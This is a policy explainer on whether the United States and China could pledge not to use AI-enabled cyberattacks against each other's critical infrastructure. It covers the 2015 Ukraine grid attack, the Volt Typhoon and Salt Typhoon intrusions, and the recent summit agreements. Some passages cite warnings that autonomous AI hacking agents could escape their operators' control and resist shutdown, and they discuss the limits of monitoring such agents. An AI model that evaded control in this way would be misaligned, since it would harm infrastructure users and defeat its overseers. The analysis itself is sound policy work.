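# Mutual limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks against critical infrastructure

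## What counts as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure?

Under a mutual limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the United States and China would promise not to use AI-assisted hacking against each other's power grids, water supplies, financial systems or nuclear systems. These are all critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. As of late November 2026, the two governments had announced no such promise.

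A mutual limit on these attacks would be a pledge, a political commitment between governments that is not legally binding. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Leaders can make a pledge on their own, and their successors can drop it without breaking any law. Presidents Trump and Xi made this kind of commitment in Shenzhen in November 2026, when they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Two months earlier, the two countries had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around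 AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She does not count them as arms control, because they don't restrict anyone's technology and have no means of verification or enforcement. A pledge on infrastructure would fall somewhere between the two, because it would be voluntary like the incident channel but would also forbid something. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which attacks it forbids.

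### The steps of an operation

A power company or a waterworks runs two kinds of computer network. The office network carries email, bills and documents. The industrial control systems run the physical equipment. Sensors measure a voltage or a water level, controllers open a valve or trip a circuit breaker, and operators watch the readings and send commands, often to distant sites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the differences in its 2023 guide to securing control systems. Office computers last three to five years, and a technician can usually install a security fix promptly or restart a faulty machine. Control equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years. Its owner must plan outages days or weeks ahead and test every software change thoroughly, and the equipment may run on operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes.

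Control systems used to have some protection because they were separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware. Companies have since connected them to office networks for remote access and business reporting, and rebuilt them with ordinary computers and internet protocols. An intruder who gets in through an employee's email may now be able to reach the systems that operate circuit breakers.

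The intruder first gets in, for instance by sending a phishing email that tricks an employee into opening a malicious attachment, or by using a stolen login for the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link that staff use to connect from elsewhere. The intruder then extends this access by collecting passwords, moving from machine to machine, and opening several hidden lines of communication so that the operation can continue if one is discovered. The next step is to reach the control systems through the link from the office network, a supplier's maintenance connection, or a laptop or USB stick that an engineer carries across. The intruder can cause an effect, such as cutting the power, only after reaching those systems.

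Access alone is not enough for this last step. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide an operation into an intrusion stage, which resembles ordinary intelligence work, and an attack stage, in which the intruder develops, tests and delivers something that will disturb the physical process as intended. Crude disruption is fairly easy, but predictable damage requires close knowledge of the plant, its engineering and its safety systems. The attacker normally builds the attack elsewhere from stolen data and tests it on similar equipment, so the victim's network can show nothing new for a long time. Assante and Lee conclude that a well-designed control network is easier to defend than an office network, because every additional step gives the defender another chance to notice the intruder.

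### Spying, pre-positioning and disruption

Cyber espionage is entering a computer system to copy information without disrupting it. Pre-positioning is gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime so that it could be disrupted later. A disruptive attack stops, damages or falsifies what a system does. Espionage and pre-positioning can look the same inside a victim's network, because both consist of getting in, staying in and learning how the plant works. They differ in what the intruder intends to do with that knowledge, which log files don't record and the intruder may not have decided yet. Assante and Lee point out that a state that broke in to spy can keep its access and turn to sabotage later if its military goals call for it.

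Two older campaigns show how little the early stages reveal about whether an attack will follow. Havex, a malicious program, gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. Its operators spread it by phishing, by infecting the websites of equipment suppliers, and by hiding it in the suppliers' software installers, which engineers then ran inside their plants. As of October 2015, researchers had seen no attack follow. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, but its early version seems to have served to collect information and may have contained no code for attacking industrial equipment. An Iranian engineer who found that version would have had good reason to call it espionage. The attackers later released a new version that searched the network for older copies and upgraded them.

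Spying can also cause damage by accident. Even scanning a control network to see what is on it may interrupt communications or make a component fail. Assante and Lee consider this a serious risk for governments, since the owner of the equipment may well mistake the failure for a deliberate attack.

Security specialists also sort intrusions by what the victim loses. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information, integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means that authorised users can get it when they need it. Espionage breaches confidentiality, and stolen information such as a grid diagram can help someone attack the grid later. A disruptive attack harms availability when operators lose the use of a system, and integrity when an intruder falsifies readings or commands. A plant ranks confidentiality below the other two, which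 is nearly the reverse of an office's priorities. In an example in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a power plant's managers see no harm in an outsider reading their sensor data, but high potential harm in its alteration or loss. They still raise the confidentiality rating of the whole control system from low to moderate, because disclosing how the system works could itself do damage.

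False data can be worse than no data. An operator whose screen goes blank knows that something is wrong, but one who sees normal readings may do nothing while a machine destroys itself, or may take a wrong action that endangers lives. Still, a pledge that forbade every breach of integrity would ban most espionage along with sabotage, because a spy who installs software on a computer has altered it without permission. The pledge would have to be worded in terms of whether the system still works for the people who depend on it, including whether it delivers power and shows accurate readings.

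### The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut the power at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, causing the first publicly acknowledged blackout from a cyberattack. The fullest technical account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre. The US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, is based on interviews with company staff by an American team that could not independently review the technical evidence. The two accounts agree on the main course of events.

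The intruders appear to have got in more than six months earlier. They emailed employees Word and Excel files, and Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the subject line was "Mobilization", a plausible topic in a country at war. Anyone who followed a prompt to enable macros, small programs inside the document, installed BlackEnergy 3, which let the intruders into the machine. SANS and E-ISAC saw no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw at this point, since macros are a standard Office feature.

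Then they collected passwords. With working logins they could pose as authorised staff and use the VPN to move from the office network into the control network, which apparently required only a username and password. CISA, more cautiously, suspected that BlackEnergy had helped the intruders steal the logins but could not confirm it. Each of the three companies used a different program to manage its grid, and the attackers learned to operate all three. They also wrote malicious firmware (a device's built-in software) for the converters that carry commands from the control room to the substations. SANS and E-ISAC judged with high confidence that the attackers had tested their tools in advance.

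At about half past three in the afternoon, operators saw cursors moving across their screens and opening circuit breakers. They could not intervene, because the attackers had locked them out of their workstations and changed the passwords. The attacks on all three companies began within half an hour of one another. To slow the repair, the attackers ruined the converters by loading their own firmware onto them, so even an operator who regained a workstation could not close the breakers remotely. They also wiped computers with a program called KillDisk. They had tampered with backup power supplies, and at one control centre the emergency power failed that evening. Meanwhile, thousands of automated or organised calls jammed one company's telephone line, so customers could not report that their power was out.

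About 225,000 customers lost power. At one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations went offline for three hours, and in most places the blackout lasted less than six hours. (SANS and E-ISAC count "at least 27" substations across the three companies but suspect that this is too low, as it must be if Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30.) The day was unusually warm for December, and Ukrainian hospitals kept generators. SANS and E-ISAC rated the impact as low relative to the country's whole grid. But according to Sobczak and Behr, the worst-hit companies ran their grids manually for months because they could not trust their own networks. In 2021 the US government updated its account to attribute the attack to Russian state hackers.

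If one of the companies had discovered the intruders that October, its investigators would have found remote-access software, stolen passwords and traces of someone studying the grid controls, all of which are consistent with either spying or sabotage. Disk-wiping software, or a timer set to cut the control room's backup power, would have pointed to sabotage because a spy has no use for either. But the attackers installed KillDisk, which wipes disks, as a final preparation, and the firmware reached the converters only during the attack itself, so unambiguous evidence appeared only around the time of the blackout.

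The attackers also caused the outage manually. Neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk could open a breaker, and CISA describes several outsiders operating the controls remotely.

### Where AI can enter

An AI-enabled attack is a cyber operation in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, with or without human direction at each step. An autonomous cyber agent chooses and carries out the steps without a human approving each one. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly distinguishes operations that humans direct with AI assistance from attacks that AI agents conduct themselves. Either could occur at any stage of an intrusion, from the first phishing email to the tripping of a circuit breaker.

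Attackers get into networks partly by writing convincing emails. In January 2016, Ukrainian energy companies received a second wave of phishing emails, made to look as if they came from the national grid company. The imitation was so good that a security specialist in Kyiv suspected it had taken either a lot of work or an insider's help. A language model can write that fluently with little effort. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a European Union agency's figure that, by early 2025, AI reportedly supported more than 80 percent of the phishing and similar deception recorded worldwide.

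A model can extend an attacker's access by sorting stolen passwords, mapping the network and picking the next machine to try. It can also read the control systems' manuals and engineering files, work that in Ukraine required the attackers to master three unfamiliar grid-management programs at once. In the last step, it can write malicious firmware or work the operators' controls itself, in place of the several people CISA describes. Testing may be harder to hand over to a model, because an attacker who wants a reliable physical effect still needs the right converter to test on, or a very good simulation of it.

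The larger change might be in how long intruders stay. In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon observe that human attackers have always had to weigh continued access against the risk of exposure, which has restrained even aggressive states. They expect autonomous agents to weaken that restraint, for example by lying dormant across many sectors before deleting data on a massive scale. This is a forecast, and defenders will also have AI to search for intruders. If it is right, though, pre-positioning will become easier, and that is the kind of intrusion hardest to tell from spying. An agent that explores a control network without human approval could also cause the kind of accidental failure that Assante and Lee warned about in 2015, and the government that launched it might not learn of the mistake before the victim does.

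## How far has each country already entered the other's infrastructure?

Chinese state hackers have broken into American power, water, transport and communications companies, and US agencies believe they did so to disrupt those services in a future crisis. The evidence for the break-ins is strong, but the agencies have inferred the purpose. China makes a similar accusation against the United States but has published much less evidence. President Trump seemed to concede that China's accusation was true when reporters raised the subject in May 2026.

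### Volt Typhoon

Most of the American evidence concerns a group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's first intrusions, on Guam and the US mainland, to mid-2021. Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies exposed the group on May 24, 2023. Microsoft then had only medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

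The agencies' joint advisory, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, is mostly about how the group avoids notice. "Living off the land" means using the administration tools built into Windows, so that security software finds no foreign program to report. Administrators type many of the same commands, so the agencies warned defenders not to assume that every matching command came from an intruder. The group also sent its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices near the victim, which made a connection from China look like one from a local internet provider.

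Nine months later, in February 2024, the US agencies went much further in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, confirming break-ins at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some victims were small companies that served larger ones or important locations. In some networks the agencies saw signs that the hackers had kept their access for at least five years, which would put the first intrusions by early 2019, well before the date Bamber and Shelley give.

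A typical intrusion began with a software flaw in a firewall, router or VPN device. The hackers obtained an administrator's password and then copied the file where a Windows network stores every user's name and scrambled password. They could crack those passwords later on their own machines. After that they did very little except return for fresh passwords. At one victim they probably copied the file from three servers over four years. In some cases they seem to have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours, when a login might have set off an alarm.

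The agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical operations. They inferred this partly because the choice of victims made little sense for ordinary spying and the hackers seemed to care more about keeping their access than using it. The hackers also tried suppliers' default passwords on industrial equipment, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported from the advisory that the group had stolen diagrams of control systems, relays and switchgear.

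The break-ins are hard to doubt, since US investigators worked inside the victims' networks and private companies saw the same methods. The allied signatures add less than they seem to, because the advisory's findings rest on American investigations. Australia and New Zealand said only that their own infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. The hackers could have had more than one purpose. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) quotes Mike Horka, a researcher who has tracked the group for three years, as saying that he had seen it take documents on military operations and that he thinks it combines espionage with pre-positioning. That weakens the argument that the group wasn't behaving like spies. But espionage doesn't explain the access to control systems, which is the best evidence that the group was preparing for an attack. The intrusions have caused no known outage.

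### The utility in Littleton, Massachusetts

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is a small public utility that supplies power to two Massachusetts towns, Littleton and Boxborough. In November 2023, the FBI phoned its assistant general manager to warn of a possible intrusion, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers Volt Typhoon lurked for nearly a year*. The utility had begun installing monitoring software from Dragos, an industrial security company, that August, but CyberInsider reports that the accompanying monitoring service was not yet fully connected. Investigators then found that the hackers had been inside the utility's network since February.

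They had come in through a firewall flaw that was already a year old, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article on the case. Accounts differ on how far they got. According to MITRE's summary, the separation between the utility's networks kept them out of the control network. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* reports that they were inside the control network for ten months. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that information about the control systems was stolen, which may explain the confusion. Companies often keep manuals and diagrams of their control equipment on office computers, so a thief can take them without accessing the equipment itself.

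The main published account of the case comes from Dragos, which had a product to sell and quoted Ketchen praising it. The FBI alerted the utility first, so the evidence that the intrusion happened doesn't depend on Dragos's word, though the explanation of the motive partly does. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) repeats the company's statement that the intrusion was part of a wider Chinese effort to pre-position in US infrastructure. The utility's size supports this, since it has few secrets worth ten months of a foreign government's time. But the hackers may also have been practising, or have broken in simply because an old flaw let them.

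### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group, spies on telephone and internet companies. CISA (2025) and its partners described activity that overlaps with this group's in an August advisory. According to the National Law Review's summary, the hackers focused on the large backbone routers that carry telecoms traffic and altered them to keep long-term access. They also reached government, transport, hotel and military networks.

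The campaign may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The hackers searched the data for particular people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance when both were candidates. The evidence for this espionage is strong, although "nearly every American" is an upper bound. A pledge against disruptive attacks would not cover espionage, but someone who can alter a backbone router to copy traffic may also be able to stop it.

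### Are the hackers still there?

A court-authorised operation in December 2023 removed malware from hundreds of the American routers that Volt Typhoon was using as relays (Justice Department, *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*). By then the group was already building a replacement. *Silent Train*, published on October 28, 2026 by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, traces the new system back to November 2023.

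The old relay network was a standing set of infected routers, which the authorities could find and clean. In the new one, the hackers link a few compromised devices into a chain, use it once against one target, erase their traces and discard it. They can build another in under two minutes. Horka, who led the research, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that this makes the system very hard to disrupt, because there is no single network to take down. His team notified hundreds of victims over three years, including water, energy, rail and emergency services, but he does not consider that a full count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports, citing unnamed sources, that the intrusions affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

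Lumen's findings are more specific than most of what officials have released, though Lumen sells security services and has a reason to make the threat sound impressive. Zetter points out that for years officials called the group highly sophisticated while giving little evidence. Investigations that followed Lumen's warnings found four confirmed zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and that have no fix) in named commercial products.

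The new method also makes removal harder to define. Sessions now last about four hours on average, and sometimes only minutes. A utility could search its network, correctly find nobody there, and have the same intruder return the next day with a valid password. The evidence that Volt Typhoon remains active is strong, but nobody outside the group can say how many American systems it could enter today.

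Less is public about Salt Typhoon. Nikita Shah wrote in CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* (2026) that two years on, the United States could not confidently say the group was out of its telecoms networks. This is one analyst's judgement, and it leaves open whether the hackers are still inside.

Expelling the two Typhoons would not by itself clear American networks of Chinese state hackers, because other groups are also at work. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains from QTFY, a group that worked through a company in Nanjing. Its victims included the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy. MeriTalk reports that QTFY sold its services to China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military, and had targeted power companies, among others, for nearly a decade.

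### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

The closest thing to a Chinese admission came at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan in these talks with the outgoing Biden administration. Most of the Americans present took this as a tacit acknowledgement that China was responsible, and as a warning.

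The account came from unnamed people on the American side, one of whom described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous. Neither government has released a transcript, and China has not confirmed the American reading. A diplomat who says that support for Taiwan has consequences may be admitting to an operation or declining to argue about it. The case against Volt Typhoon does not depend on this report, which is moderate evidence that Chinese officials said something the Americans could hear as an admission and weaker evidence that they meant it as one.

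### The Chinese case

Beijing publicly denies that Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the group was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power, partly because the same internet addresses appeared in research on both groups. Later that year the center accused American agencies of inventing the affair. Shared addresses are poor evidence about hackers who work through other people's routers, and a ransomware gang would have little reason to stay in a water company's network for years without demanding money. But there is a gap in the public evidence, since US agencies have published far more about the group's methods than about how they tied it to Beijing. The difficulty of establishing who carried out an operation, known as attribution, is a problem for any pledge.

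China made its most detailed accusation in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre keeps and broadcasts China's standard time, and banks, power grids and telephone networks depend on accurate time signals. According to the ministry, the NSA began in 2022 by stealing data from employees' phones, used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers in 2023, and then deployed 42 hacking tools and tried to reach the high-precision timing system. The earlier steps would be espionage, but the attempt to reach the timing system could have been pre-positioning, for the same reasons that apply to Volt Typhoon.

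The accusation gives dates, a named victim and a sequence of events, so it deserves more weight than a general complaint. But it comes from the accusing government's security service, and no outside investigator has had the access to the centre that private companies had to Volt Typhoon's American victims. The US government has not confirmed the accusation. It is weak to moderate evidence that the US broke in, and weak evidence that it planned to cause disruption.

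Early in 2026, news reports said that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about using AI tools for automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict. One person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking called this a response to what China was doing. On March 2, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied that the United States had attacked and pre-positioned in China's critical infrastructure even before AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). She named no victim or date. She said that Beijing had raised its concerns through several channels and would take all necessary measures to protect itself.

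The reports describe talks about a capability and rest at least partly on an unnamed source. They are moderate evidence of American interest in Chinese grids but no evidence that an AI system has entered one. Later accounts can blur this distinction. *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, describes the reconnaissance as preparation for cyberattacks in a conflict, which is a firmer purpose than finding flaws that someone could exploit.

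Trump made his remark two months later, on the flight home from his summit with Xi in Beijing. When reporters asked whether he had raised cybersecurity, he said that he had and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China. He added, "You know, what they do, we do too." CSIS called this a significant concession for a sitting president because it treated the two countries' conduct as equivalent.

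Trump was speaking on the record about operations he has the authority to order, so his remark is strong evidence that the United States hacks Chinese targets. He did not say which targets, and the attacks Xi complained of could have been against ministries, military networks or power companies. There is little public evidence on whether American hackers are already inside China's grid or water systems. That may be partly because Chinese companies and agencies publish less about intrusions than American ones do, and because the best American operations would have gone undetected.

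## What limits have been proposed, and what have the two governments agreed?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to one American official, they also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. Neither publicly promised to keep his hackers out of the other's infrastructure. People outside government have proposed stricter limits, but they disagree about what to forbid and who should obey.

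### The proposals

According to summaries, Rosen and Kraprayoon's April 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay proposes that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. IAPS, the institute where both work, published a short notice about the essay, *In Foreign Affairs*, which lists new international norms among the things governments need to establish but does not mention a ban between the two countries.

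In *Cyber Redlines and China*, an op-ed for the Institute for Security and Technology, Vish (2026) calls on Washington to declare a red line against the mere presence of Chinese hackers in civilian utilities. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, has proposed monitoring AI agents in real time. Another American proposal is for AI laboratories to police themselves and share warnings.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Whom it would bind | How it would be enforced |
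|---|---|---|---|
| Ban associated with Rosen and Kraprayoon | Autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure | Both governments | By detecting agents and establishing who is responsible for them |
| Red line from Vish | Access to civilian systems that are of no use to a spy | China | By American sanctions and other costs |
| Mundie's monitoring | Whatever behaviour the monitors look for | Whoever runs the monitored agents | By catching the behaviour as it happens |
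| Self-policing by laboratories | Misuse of a company's models | AI companies | By the companies themselves |

The ban on autonomous attacks is the only one of these proposals that resembles a mutual pledge, and both countries have a selfish reason to want it. Rosen and Kraprayoon warn that AI agents could escape their operators' control and become impossible to shut down. They cite NotPetya, the 2017 attack on Ukraine attributed to Russia, which caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide and paralysed companies in Russia. They also report that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. American and Chinese companies run much of the same software, so an agent that escaped while attacking one country's grid could spread to the other's.

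But the ban would not cover most of today's hacking. It would not have covered the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which people carried out by hand. It also would not cover Volt Typhoon's years of collecting passwords, unless the two governments counted access to a utility as an attack on it.

Vish's red line is aimed at that access. She wants Washington to stop tolerating Chinese access to systems that have "zero espionage value" and could only be useful for harming civilians. An intruder's purpose is very hard to prove, so she tries to avoid having to prove it: "Regardless of intent, mere presence is enough." The hackers who spent ten months in the Littleton utility's network would have broken this rule whether or not they meant to turn off the power, and whether or not they used AI.

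Deciding which systems have no espionage value is difficult. A small waterworks holds little worth stealing, but a power company's files may show which lines supply a naval base, and Volt Typhoon did take documents on military operations from some of its victims. Beijing could say that its hackers were after such information. The two governments would then be arguing about intent again, this time over whether the victim's files were worth stealing. The rule looks most workable for places like Littleton, where that excuse is hardest to believe.

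Vish wants the United States to announce the red line and punish China for crossing it, but she does not ask the United States to accept the same rule. Her proposal is in keeping with the March 2026 National Cyber Strategy, which promises to make attackers lose more than they gain by attacking the United States. Her examples of penalties include enforcing the 2022 law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour more strictly, and doing more to stop sanctioned oil from reaching China. She wants the penalties to be proportionate, public, coordinated with allies, and easy to impose and lift.

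She acknowledges that such threats can fail. In 2021 President Biden warned Russia that the United States would act if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs. By early 2022, Washington was using its sanctions and other pressure to respond to the invasion of Ukraine instead, and in 2023 ransomware attacks on American infrastructure surged again. A threat against China could fail for a similar reason. Since she wrote, the two countries have arranged to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, and an administration that wants to protect that deal may not risk it over a break-in at a small utility.

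Real-time monitoring has the advantage of speed. Rosen and Kraprayoon write that agents can already do in minutes what takes human experts hours, which leaves no time for a diplomatic complaint. But a monitor covers only the agents connected to it. Although companies might accept one in their commercial products, the NSA and China's Ministry of State Security have strong reasons to run secret operations on their own computers, where a rival can't see them. Monitoring could therefore help against criminals and runaway agents but miss attacks by the two governments.

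Self-policing by laboratories has the same weakness, although it has worked at least once against a state. In late 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Anthropic's technology, with little human supervision, against about 30 Western targets, including critical infrastructure. Anthropic could do this because the hackers were using its service. A company can't see how people use a model that they download and run themselves. It also seems unlikely that a Chinese laboratory would warn Americans about its own government's operations, or that an American laboratory would warn Beijing about the NSA's.

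### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The May summit in Beijing produced a trade council but no announced limit on hacking, though Trump said the leaders complained to each other about it.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a narrower idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The "notification mechanism", as he called it, was meant to deal with AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The Americans kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

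Xi accepted a version of it within the week, during his state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Each government published its own account. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel "for SI incidents".

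Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Beijing left it out of its version. The two sides probably mean the same technology. However, many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could say that the model involved was not superintelligent. The texts also differ on whether the next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" (the American version) or "in November 2026" (the Chinese version).

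Neither passage on AI mentions cyberattacks or infrastructure, and none of the eight points on the Chinese list limits what either country may do to the other's networks. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter a great deal during a blackout of unknown origin, but it too would be an agreement to talk rather than to limit attacks.

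In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He warned that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

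The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted some minimum guardrails on AI but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

The statement on military AI came from Bessent, on CNBC the next day. His fullest remarks are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He first said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave a narrower version that covers only the start of a major operation, saying that "no major military operation should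 be launched without a human being involved".

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is vaguer than any of Bessent's versions, but also broader, because it is not confined to armed forces. Xinhua reports that Xi urged this, not that the two men agreed to it, and does not mention military action. There is strong evidence that the leaders discussed human control, but weaker evidence that Xi accepted a rule about major military operations, because that claim rests on one American official speaking on television.

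Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects tariffs and the trade truce to be the main unresolved issues.

### Why the incident channel is not a promise of restraint

A government can use the incident channel as intended and still attack the other's power grid, because it would have no reason to report an attack it had ordered. The channel lets each government report an incident and, presumably, answer questions about one. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would be useful after an accident. If a Chinese company's agent escaped during testing and reached an American utility, a quick call from Beijing could help the utility remove it and reassure Washington that nobody had ordered an attack.

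Cooperation against other attackers is similarly limited, because the two governments can arrest the same criminals while their own hackers remain in each other's networks, much as rival spy agencies have long shared tips about terrorists. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The two countries already work together against drug traffickers and telephone fraud, and Xinhua credits them with jointly solving several drug cases and arresting dozens of suspects. They could do the same with criminals who use AI to hack hospitals, which would be worthwhile.

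A dispute in November showed that even this kind of cooperation may be difficult. In October, cyberattacks had shut off refrigerators at about 150 French grocery stores, and French authorities blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Bessent said that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model, and that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese professor who questioned the basis for the claim, since Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

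If Bessent was right, this was a serious incident involving a Chinese model, which the channel might be meant to handle. It would not have broken a pledge between the United States and China, because the accused attacker was Iranian and the victims were French. Beijing would have had nothing to report unless it accepted that the model was Chinese.

### Could the Shenzhen statement cover cyber operations?

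Bessent's wording doesn't exclude them. If a military cyber command blacked out a large region, most people would call that a major military operation, and on his account a human would have to be involved in launching it. The statement might therefore rule out a system that automatically shut down the other country's grid in retaliation when it detected an incoming attack.

The statement would not cover much more. Breaking into a utility and waiting there is unlikely to count as a major operation, since nothing visible happens. Civilian agencies might also say that the statement doesn't apply to them. China's Ministry of State Security is not part of the country's armed forces, and the QTFY hackers worked through a company.

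The word "involved" is also weak. An officer could approve a campaign against a hundred power companies, then leave an AI agent to choose the targets, methods and timing for a month, and a human would still have been involved in the launch. The two governments have not publicly addressed the separate question of how closely people must supervise an agent before it stops being autonomous.

More basically, the statement covers who makes a decision and puts no target off limits. A general who personally ordered the destruction of a city's water system would have complied with it. Xi's wording may be slightly better in one respect, because if AI must always remain under human control, neither country should release an agent it cannot call back, whether for war, spying or research. Beijing has not said it reads the sentence this way, but American negotiators could ask.

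### Should the two countries negotiate limits at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander, two writers on technology policy, would limit the talks to technical exchange. Engineers can compare ways of testing a model without revealing anything about secret operations, and neither side has to trust or verify the other's promises. A negotiation over hacking would soon run into Beijing's denial that it controls Volt Typhoon, and it is hard to bargain over the withdrawal of hackers whom one side says it never sent. If that dispute ended the AI talks, the two countries could lose the incident channel before anyone had used it.

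An obvious objection is that technical exchange does nothing about the intrusions, which have continued through every summit. The governments also don't have to negotiate the two subjects together. In September, they dealt with AI incidents in one arrangement and left crisis communication to their militaries in another, so they could discuss infrastructure separately and keep a failure there from disrupting the other efforts. On balance, separate talks seem the better course. But MacCarthy and Schonander's approach may be a sensible first step even for people who want a ban, because the two sides will need to agree on what an AI incident is before they can prohibit causing one.

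The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, opposes any arms control with Beijing. The history of hacking gives this view some support. China's denials of past hacking suggest that it would also deny breaking a pledge, and the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking eroded within a few years. The United States could give up useful access to Chinese networks in exchange for a pledge that China might not keep.

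This objection is strong against a promise by both sides to remove their hackers, since neither could tell whether the other had done so. It is weaker against a promise not to cause blackouts in peacetime. A blackout is at least noticeable, even if proving who caused it is hard, and the United States could keep its defences, its spies and its right to respond. It would still be giving something up, as the Pentagon's reported interest in finding flaws in Chinese power grids shows, but American officials should rarely want to use that option in peacetime.

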